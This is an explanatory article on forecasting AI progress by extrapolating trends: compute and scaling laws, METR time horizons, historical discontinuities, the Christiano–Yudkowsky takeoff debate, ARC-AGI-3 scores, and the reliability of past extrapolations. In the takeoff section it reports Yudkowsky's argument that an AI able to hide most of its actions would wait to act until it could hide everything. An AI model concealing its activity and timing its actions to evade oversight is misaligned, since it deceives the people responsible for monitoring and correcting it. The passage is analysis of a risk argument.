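# Continuity of past trends in forecasting AI capability progress

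## How AI timelines are extrapolated

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, usually expressed as a probability distribution over dates. The level can be broad, such as doing most economically valuable work at least as well as people do (one common definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI), or narrow, such as finishing a month-long programming project without help. Some timelines come from surveys of researchers or from prediction markets. Many of the quantitative ones come from extrapolation, in which a forecaster finds a pattern in a series of past values and extends it into the future.

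Forecasters can project the inputs used to build AI systems and estimate what capabilities those inputs will produce, or they can extend a record of what AI systems have been able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, treats these as separate methods, compute-centric models and empirical trend extrapolation. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its authors checked and revised it.) The methods are more alike than their names suggest, because a measured trend in capabilities also depends on inputs.

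### The inputs and effective compute

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Data is the text and other material the model learns from. Compute is the number of calculations used to train or run the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithms are the design of the network and the methods of training it. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and it rises as algorithms improve.

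The usual example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The compute that it takes to match AlexNet's score has fallen about threefold a year since then, on the estimate that Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, adopt. They work at Google DeepMind, and they use this figure to calculate the growth of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Compute per dollar rises about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times:

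1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year, or a factor of ten billion over a decade.

The rounding matters much less than the uncertainty about algorithms. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the compute needed for a fixed score halves every 9 to 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of only 1.7 to 2.5 times a year. If hardware and spending grow as above, effective compute grows over a decade by a factor of about 10^8 if algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 1.7 a year, and about 10^13.5 if it rises sixfold.

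Forecasters care about this quantity because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a regular relation between the inputs and a model's prediction error, or loss. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues refined it in 2022. In its simplest form it is a power law,

L(C) = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. Each doubling of C cuts the loss by the same fraction. If b were 0.05, for instance, a doubling would cut it by 3.4% and a tenfold increase by 11%, whether the model was small or huge to begin with. Similar laws hold for the amount of data.

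Sarma and colleagues describe these laws as surprisingly consistent over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But the laws only predict a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, so using them to forecast when AI will gain useful abilities requires a further assumption about how loss relates to ability.

### From inputs to a date

To extrapolate an AI timeline, forecasters project the inputs, multiply them to get effective compute, map that to ability, set a threshold, and find the date when the projection crosses it.

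In 2022, Epoch AI made a short extrapolation based only on the raw compute used in the largest training runs. That compute had doubled about every six months since the deep-learning era began around 2010, compared with roughly every 20 months before. Because spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, Epoch assumed that growth would return to the slower pace after about 8, 12 or 18 years, and gave the 8-year case three quarters of the weight. Its thresholds were researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", six estimates from 2020 of the training compute a transformative AI system might need. The projection passes the lowest anchor in August 2030, the median one (about 10^34.4 FLOP) in August 2046 and the highest in May 2072. The central dates therefore differ by almost 42 years depending on the threshold. Epoch described the results as "projections, not predictions".

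Epoch left algorithmic progress out of its projection. Adding a threefold yearly gain from 2022 on would raise the projection for 2030 from 10^28.7 to about 10^32.5 effective FLOP, and the one for 2040 from 10^32.4 to about 10^41. The median anchor would then fall in the 2030s instead of in 2046.

An anchor also makes ability all or nothing. Erdil and colleagues use a gradual mapping. They write T for the effective compute at which AI could do essentially every task in the economy, and they let automation start to rise at a point Δ orders of magnitude below T. In between, the share of tasks that AI can do, f, climbs in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute C:

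f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (1 − log₁₀(T/C) / Δ)

Here f₀ is the share that machines already do. Every tenfold gain in C adds the same slice of the economy. If Δ were 5 and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the passage from the first new task to the last would take five years; at fourfold a year it would take a little over eight. The authors chose the straight line for convenience and note that the model would accept any other curve. Nobody has measured T, and different guesses at it can shift the date by many years. (The inputs in GATE do not simply follow their past trend, either: a simulated planner decides how much to invest.)

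### Extending a measured series

The mapping from compute to ability is the hardest step to defend, but forecasters can avoid it by extrapolating measured ability directly. Two data series dominate this kind of work.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, maintains the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They assembled 170 software and research tasks, from picking out a file in a few seconds to projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the average time of the successful ones set the length of most tasks; for 21 tasks the researchers estimated it. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a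 curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. A horizon of 12 hours therefore means that the system has a 50% chance of success on a task that takes a human 12 hours, not that it works for 12 hours or succeeds at every shorter task.

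OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizons lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, which means they grew exponentially. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, because AI systems soon approach full marks on any single one. A statistical model estimates each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. It relies on systems that took several of the same tests to place old and new systems on one scale. Genewein and colleagues consider this approach, called "benchmark stitching", a sound basis for extrapolation. The ECI derives difficulty from the AI systems' own scores, whereas METR derives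 it from how long humans take to do the tasks.

The drawback is that the points don't correspond to any everyday unit. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. A forecaster can easily extend the line of top scores to 180, but then has to say what a system with 180 points could do.

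### A working month as the target

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its value after a time t is

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/D)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start and D the doubling time. Turned round, the time to reach a target h is D · log₂(h/h₀).

A forecaster might want to predict when AI will reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours would require a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. How long those doublings take depends on which period the forecaster fits the trend to. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models from 2019 to 2025. Using Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version with more long tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

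The starting value is also uncertain. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The table gives the number of days from Opus 4.6's release to a 167-hour horizon.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
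| 89 days | 450 | 338 | 119 |
| 131 days | 663 | 498 | 175 |
| 207 days | 1,048 | 786 | 277 |

In the middle column, the dates run from January 2027 to about the start of April 2028. Public argument is mostly about the doubling time, but the starting value changes the forecast date about as much. The dates span 488 days across the middle row and 448 days down the middle column. Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single horizon, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together. The slope helps with estimating the rate of progress, but forecasting a date also requires the level.

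These numbers illustrate sensitivity and are not a forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks, and the target here is ten times that. Time Horizon 1.1 had already raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even this larger set as "nearly saturated". By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

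### What the forecaster holds fixed

Sarma and colleagues identify the method's limitation: "Trend extrapolation assumes continuity". It therefore cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Their own analysis, they add, largely assumes that current trends persist. Continuity here covers four separate assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

One assumption behind these extrapolations is that the inputs to AI progress will keep growing. This applies even to METR's measured time horizons, although the doubling formula includes no inputs. A doubling time of 207 days means the time horizon grows about 3.4 times a year, while effective compute grew about 11 times a year according to Genewein and colleagues. The time horizon has therefore risen roughly with the square root of effective compute. If that relation is real, and spending on hardware stops growing while the other factors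 keep their pace, effective compute will grow 4.5 times a year and the doubling time will lengthen to about 333 days. Money, chips, power and data all have limits, and extending the METR trend assumes that none of these limits will slow growth before the target date.

Extrapolating from inputs also requires that the relation between inputs and ability hold. Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in ability, exponential growth, or anything in between, and they note cases in which simple scaling laws break down. Ability can also grow faster than a forecast from training compute alone would predict. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic's internal research in late 2026 and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times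 as fast since October 2025 as before, with no matching acceleration in training compute.

An hour of "human time" also depends on which human is timed. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. AI ability also varies a great deal between kinds of work, and the original tasks all came from software engineering and research, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges. The rate of progress differs even within software. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. However, although models did worse on "messier" tasks, which are closer to the disorder of real work, they improved on them at a similar pace. This is some evidence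 that the slope carries over to such work, though at a lower level.

Finally, the threshold has to be fixed and has to mark something worth forecasting. A 50% success rate is low for work that someone wants to delegate. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, so reaching the same horizon at 80% takes another 2 to 2.6 doublings, or 414 to 535 days at one doubling every 207 days. The differences between thresholds are far larger for AGI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

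## What it means for a trend to continue

People who call AI progress continuous can mean three things. They may mean that the level of capability doesn't jump, so no system lands far above the trend set by its predecessors. They may mean that the growth rate stays the same, so a measure that has doubled every seven months will keep doing so. Or they may mean that the process behind the growth stays the same, for instance that developers keep getting better models by training bigger networks on more data. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes the first two. It doesn't strictly require the third, though an unchanged process is often the reason for trusting the line.

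### Level, rate and process come apart

Warships show how a series can avoid jumps while its growth rate changes all the time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a history of abrupt technological change that the research group last updated substantially in 2020, covers the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships between 1637 and 1876. Against a linear or exponential trend, their tonnage jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress eleven times. Against a hyperbola it never did. A hyperbola has the form

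y = a / (T − t)

where t is the date, T is a fixed date in the future and a is a constant. Its yearly growth rate is 1/(T − t), which is 5% twenty years before T, 10% ten years before and 20% five years before. The curve has no break anywhere, yet anyone who extrapolates it at the current growth rate will guess too low. It also can't last, because y becomes infinite at T. For the warships, T fell in the late 1860s. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, has the impression that not much happened when the date came. Shipbuilders apparently took forty years to surpass the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s.

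A growth rate can also stay steady when the process behind it changes. According to AI Impacts, the airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, even though jets had taken the record from propeller planes in the 1940s. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, beat another jet's record by enough to put it 19 years ahead of the trend, and growth then rose to 129 mph a year.

Telecommunications went through even more changes of technology, from the telegraph to optical fibre, without a large jump. The usual measure of progress is the amount of information a line can carry multiplied by the distance it can carry it. Between 1840 and 2015, this never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend. A level can also jump while the technology stays much the same. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, 227 years ahead of the altitude trend. Grace suggests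 that such a weapon may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, since it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

### The size of a jump

To compare jumps in ship size with jumps in airspeed, a forecaster can convert them into years of progress at the earlier rate:

J = (ln x − ln x*) / g

The size of a jump, in years of progress at the earlier rate, is ln(x/x*)/g, where x is the new level, x* is the level the earlier trend gives for the same date, and g is the earlier yearly growth in ln x. If a series grows 10% a year, g is ln 1.1, or 0.0953. If it then triples overnight, the jump is ln 3 / 0.0953, or about 11.5 years. If the tripling takes a year, the earlier trend accounts for one of those 11.5 years, so the jump is about 10.5 years.

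AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the equivalent calculation for a series that grows by a fixed amount. If the series stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that actually passed leaves a jump of 95 years.

Whether a trend has continued depends heavily on which curve the researcher takes as the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were growing hyperbolically.

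Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends just as much on how fast the series was already growing. METR's time horizon doubles every 207 days, so if it tripled overnight, the jump would equal only 0.9 years of progress at the previous rate. A ten-year jump would multiply the horizon by about 200,000, from one hour to a century of full-time work. AI Impacts' threshold of ten years is sensible for bridges but far too high for AI. It would exclude a two-year jump in the time horizon, even though that would be an 11.5-fold increase, enough to make most forecasts badly wrong.

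### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts looked for jumps, which it calls discontinuities, to get a base rate for AI. The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google for abrupt-looking graphs, and offering a bounty, which Discover reported as $50 to $500 for a strong example. They ended up with 38 series in 21 areas of technology. They found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, including 39 of more than a hundred years', though 18 of the series had no jumps.

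Many of the 88 discontinuities come from data so sparse or noisy that a point far off the trend line would not be surprising. The researchers judged 20 to be clear departures from an established trend, and 14 of those were equivalent to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events produced these 14, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons.

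The speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at least seven times, and by more than a hundred years' worth twice, with Columbus's second voyage and with the first non-stop flight in 1919. The flight is more instructive because aeroplanes didn't change abruptly that year. As Grace reconstructs it, they had been getting faster and flying further since 1903. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 mph, which an ocean liner would average by 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it couldn't cross an ocean. By the time planes could fly the roughly 1,600 miles non-stop, they had been getting faster for sixteen years, so the first crossing was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

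Intercontinental missiles did the same for weapons in 1957, and Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have seen that jump coming. An unpowered projectile must start out extremely fast to reach another continent, so the first missile with that range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. A forecaster who follows only the headline series can therefore miss a jump that a steadier underlying series would have revealed.

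The investigation provides less evidence about AI. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network often described as a breakthrough, did not produce a jump of more than ten years in the error rate on ImageNet, the competition it won. Grace puts it only a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend consisted of two years of results, and a few years is a lot in a field moving so fast. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 are better evidence. They rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

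People proposed these cases because they looked abrupt, so the sample can't show how often technologies jump in general. AI Impacts concedes that the sample is probably "heavily skewed" and treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. That is reasonable, although the researchers covered some series only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. It still leaves open which kind of series AI progress is. The 16 series about features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, and the other 22 had 0.7. Series that tracked how well a product did its main job jumped much less than those that tracked a side feature. AI benchmarks probably belong with the performance measures, because developers work hard to raise them, but six such series are a small sample.

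Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 series had a sharp change in growth rate at some point, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, jumped in 1987 by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and its growth rate rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Part of the pattern may come from the method, since the first data point on a steeper slope registers as a jump if the points are far apart. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump shouldn't simply assume that growth will continue from the new level at the old rate.

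### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument about continuity in AI is a written exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano on 14 and 15 September 2021. Both are AI safety researchers who expect AI to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether it will do so along trends that people can see beforehand.

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, compared with around 3% today, and Christiano expects growth to speed up from there. Once AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, he says, the next doubling of research speed might take six months, and the one after that three. He rules out a jump from today's growth straight to a one-year doubling. In yearly figures, that jump would put output 22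 years ahead of the 3% trend, while a step from 3% growth to 19% would put it just under five years ahead.

His main reason is that developers are trying to make useful systems. If an ability is valuable, somebody will build and sell a poor version as soon as it is profitable. Earlier systems could therefore do practically the same thing as the decisive system, but more slowly. If one AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, and the earlier one would already have changed everything. He thinks big leaps happen where few people have been trying. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, came from a large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers, and even then he puts the jump at a few years of progress. By the time AI is close to transforming the economy, he expects that trillions of dollars will have gone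 into it and that the easy leaps will already have been made.

Yudkowsky grants that there will be precursors and that some part of any development will turn out to have been smooth, but he thinks this doesn't matter. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 further neutrons on average, but grows exponentially if each produces 1.001. A tiny, smooth change in the input is enough to move it from one outcome to the other. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI has a threshold of this kind, and that an AI's incentives might have one too, because a system that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason not to act until it could hide everything.

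Christiano responds to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees by pointing out that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could increase rapidly as a side effect, whereas AI developers select for usefulness directly. Yudkowsky thinks this only shows that AI might go differently, and that the human case still proves that a small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability.

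Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what ordinary economic growth implies for AI timelines. Yudkowsky expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep early AI from having much effect, so that world output will "stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". He therefore doesn't treat ordinary growth figures as evidence that transformative AI is far away, while Christiano considers them quite strong evidence.

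Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with revenue that might start below $10 million a year and double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's coding model of that year, stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. METR's time horizons have since risen in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Christiano's view suggests such a trend, but Yudkowsky's does not exclude it, because progress can be steady before a sudden jump, just as a reactor gives steady readings below its critical threshold. When their exchange resumed that November, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from just 100,000 frames. He thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. But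 they had not agreed beforehand on a data series and a baseline, so nobody can say how many years of progress EfficientZero jumped.

### A leap from 0.5% to 62.7%

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, looks like the sort of case Yudkowsky had in mind. Players get unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% and called it "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

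The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it remembers between moves. With a second harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories, Astra reached 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage widely compared that figure with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

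Calling even that a jump requires an earlier trend, and the benchmark had no history before March, so the only baseline is the rise in scores since then. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in late July, after about four months, and Astra reached 62.7% six weeks later. The pace increased from 7.4 percentage points a month to 24, so Astra's score came about three months sooner than the earlier pace implied.

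Percentage points are a poor scale for a score that can't go below 0 or above 100. If ability rises steadily, the score on a fixed test rises slowly while nearly every question is too hard, quickly through the middle of the range, and slowly again near the top. Statisticians correct for this with log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. On that scale, the best score rose by 1.1 a month from March to late July and by 1.0 a month from then to September, so Astra's result no longer looks like a jump. The apparent acceleration therefore depends on the choice of scale, though three data points from two companies can't establish a trend.

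The way models play the games makes the middle of the curve even steeper. ARC Prize found a "binary-like pattern" in which a model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it works out the rules of a game. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. Because of this pattern, a model's score on each game goes from almost no credit to almost full credit when its understanding passes some point, much as planes entered the transatlantic record only when they had the range.

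Memory is another such threshold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the Standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Astra scored above 96% with a similar harness at every level of reasoning effort, though on a different set of games. That gap is too wide for the harness alone to explain, and it is the best evidence that Astra was much better at this kind of task. But TNW mentions that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so much of the ability may already have been in the older model.

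A jump in general ability should also have appeared on broader measures. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a September 2026 data insight from Epoch AI. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend predicted about 165 by Astra's release, and Astra scored 166. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, TNW found Astra level with the model it replaced. An average over many tests can hide a large gain in one skill, so Astra may still have improved faster than the trend at learning unfamiliar games. But the two indexes make a jump in general ability in September 2026 unlikely, so the 62.7% gave forecasters little reason to change their timelines for it.

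## Why, and how far, a past trend is evidence about the future

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that the future will resemble the past. The philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can prove this. We can't prove it by logic, because the sun could fail to rise tomorrow without contradiction. We can't prove it from experience either, because to argue that the assumption will keep working since it always has is to rely on the assumption itself. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. It affects every forecast equally, including the forecast that a trend is about to break, so on its own it gives no reason to prefer a short AI timeline or a long one.

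### The same points fit many curves

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a version of the problem that causes forecasters more trouble. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. If emeralds stay green, those first examined after the date will be green, but if they stay grue, those will be blue. To make a prediction, a forecaster therefore has to specify which things will go on as before.

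The same trouble arises with a series of numbers. Suppose a quantity stands at 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years, which we can number 0, 1 and 2. The exponential 2^t fits these points exactly, but so does 1 + t/2 + t²/2. For year 3 the two curves give 8 and 7, which a noisy measurement might not separate. For year 10 they give 1,024 and 56. In general, if a curve f(t) passes through n points at the dates t₁ to tₙ, then so does

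f(t) + c · (t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ)

for any value of c, because the added product is zero at every date on which somebody took a measurement. More data will eliminate some of these curves, but infinitely many always remain.

Choosing the simplest curve is of limited help, because a line that is straight on a logarithmic scale bends on a linear one, and the forecaster has to pick the scale. Goodman answered that people rightly prefer patterns they have already projected successfully, such as "green", and he called these patterns entrenched. This doesn't satisfy Hume's sceptic, but it is useful advice. The reasons for extending one curve rather than another have to come from outside the series, either from the record of similar trends or from knowledge of what drives this one.

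### An argument from ignorance

A forecaster who knows nothing about the cause of a trend still knows how long it has lasted. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) uses that duration to make a default forecast. Alexander is answering people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, the S-shaped curves that level off at a ceiling. He agrees, but points out that this isn't enough to predict when a trend will level off.

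Alexander's default is Lindy's law, under which a process that has gone on for some time will go on for about as long again. He gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. An eruption in the next hour is quite likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but very unlikely if it was 100,000 years ago.

The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend will last L years in total and someone comes across it at a random moment, when it is a years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, a/L, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will last at least t more years if L is at least a + t, which means that the fraction is no more than a/(a + t). So

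P(the trend lasts at least t more years) = a / (a + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so its age, a, is 7 years. The chance that the trend continues for at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%. There is a 22% chance that it changes before then, by either speeding up or slowing down.

Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because a/(a + t) falls too slowly for the area under it to be finite. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from about four months to 133 years. This forecast is very weak and doesn't obviously favour people who expect the trend to continue. If a timeline requires today's trend to hold for another fifteen years, the rule puts the chance of that at only 32%.

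The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People started arguing about the AI trend once it had become impressive, which may happen shortly before a trend reaches its limits. One critic objects that someone who applied the rule to a show every night would predict, on its closing night, that it was only halfway through its run. This is true but doesn't refute the rule, which errs in each direction half the time. For a trend that lasts 20 years, the median forecast is too short during the first ten years and too long during the last ten. But the rule can't help a forecaster who already has some reason to think that the trend is young or old.

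Another weak point is that the rule doesn't specify which trend to use, so a forecaster can choose the starting date. If they use the rapid growth of compute in the largest training runs, which began around 2010, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 11%. If they use the faster doubling of METR's time horizons, which began around 2024, the chance is 50%.

Actual knowledge should override Lindy's law. Applied to a woman of 80, the law gives even odds that she will live to 160. Alexander accepts this and applies the law only in cases of real ignorance. An epidemiologist can forecast the end of an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it, and an engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at around 3,500 km/h. He argues that someone who thinks AI progress will stop soon should either offer a model of why or explain why Lindy's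 law isn't their default. That is fair, but the same burden of proof falls on someone who is confident that progress will continue for decades.

For short forecasts, the rule matches what many practitioners already believe. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, accepts that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. The rule gives a ten-year-old trend an 83% chance of lasting two more years. But Yudkowsky and Soares decline to name a date for smarter-than-human AI, because they think nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to it.

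### What hindcasts found

Researchers can get some evidence of how far to trust extrapolation by checking how well it has worked for other technologies. In a hindcast, they make a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then compare it with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, from transistors and aluminium to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of annual costs for each. They compared several formulas, of which two matter most here. The generalised form of Moore's law makes the cost y of one unit fall exponentially with time, and Wright's law makes it fall with x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever produced:

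Moore: y = B · e^(−mt)

Wright: y = B · x^(−w)

For each year in each series, the researchers fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast every later year, which gave 37,745 errors across five formulas. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. With errors measured in powers of ten, the square root of the error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.2 after five years, 1.5 after ten and nearly 3 after twenty. For a cost that falls 10% a year, a factor of 1.5 is about four years of progress.

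A forecaster also needs to know in advance how wrong a particular forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive this from a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In an ordinary trend line, a shock in one year has no effect on later years, because the series returns to the line. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks add up.

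A forecast t years ahead can go wrong in two ways. It misses t future shocks, which contribute t · K² to the variance of the error. It also uses an estimate of the drift from only m yearly changes. The variance of that estimate is K²/m, and the mistake repeats every year for t years, so it contributes t² · K²/m. Together,

error variance = K² · (t + t²/m)

With m = 7, the bracket is 2 + 4/7 = 2.57 at two years ahead and 7 + 49/7 = 14 at seven, so the standard deviation of the error is 1.6K after two years and 3.7K after seven. At two years, future shocks account for about 78% of the variance. At seven years, half of the variance comes from not knowing the trend's true rate, and beyond seven years that share exceeds half.

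Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They fitted the drift to only five yearly changes at a time and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with time as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Unusually fast or slow progress in one year tended to carry over into the next, and once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. They found no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

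They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, with K roughly three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If METR's time horizons behaved the same way, the formula would give a standard error of about 1.2 years of progress for a forecast two years ahead and 2.9 years for one seven years ahead. Allowing for the clustering of good and bad years would raise the seven-year figure to nearly four years. This is only an illustration, since the sample measures costs rather than abilities and the time horizon has grown faster than anything in it. But it suggests that a range of a few months is far too narrow for a seven-year forecast.

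Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 years they tested. This counts against estimating the AI doubling time only from models released since 2024, unless there is independent evidence that the underlying rate has changed.

However, the record probably makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole recorded history, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting partway through those histories wouldn't have known which ones to leave out. Both groups also used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep long cost records for products that survive. The hindcasts are good evidence that established trends tend to continue, but weaker evidence about whether a new trend will become established.

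### When extension worked and when it failed

Simply extending a trend has most clearly outperformed expert forecasts when the experts expected the trend to level off. Alexander describes a chart by A.E. Hoekstra of successive solar power forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Each year the forecasters expected installations to stop growing, but installations kept growing at much the same rate. Similarly, United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that declines in countries' birth rates would slow, but the declines continued at the same pace. Birth rates have to stop falling at some point, and Alexander thinks South Korea's may have done so in 2025, long after the demographers first expected it.

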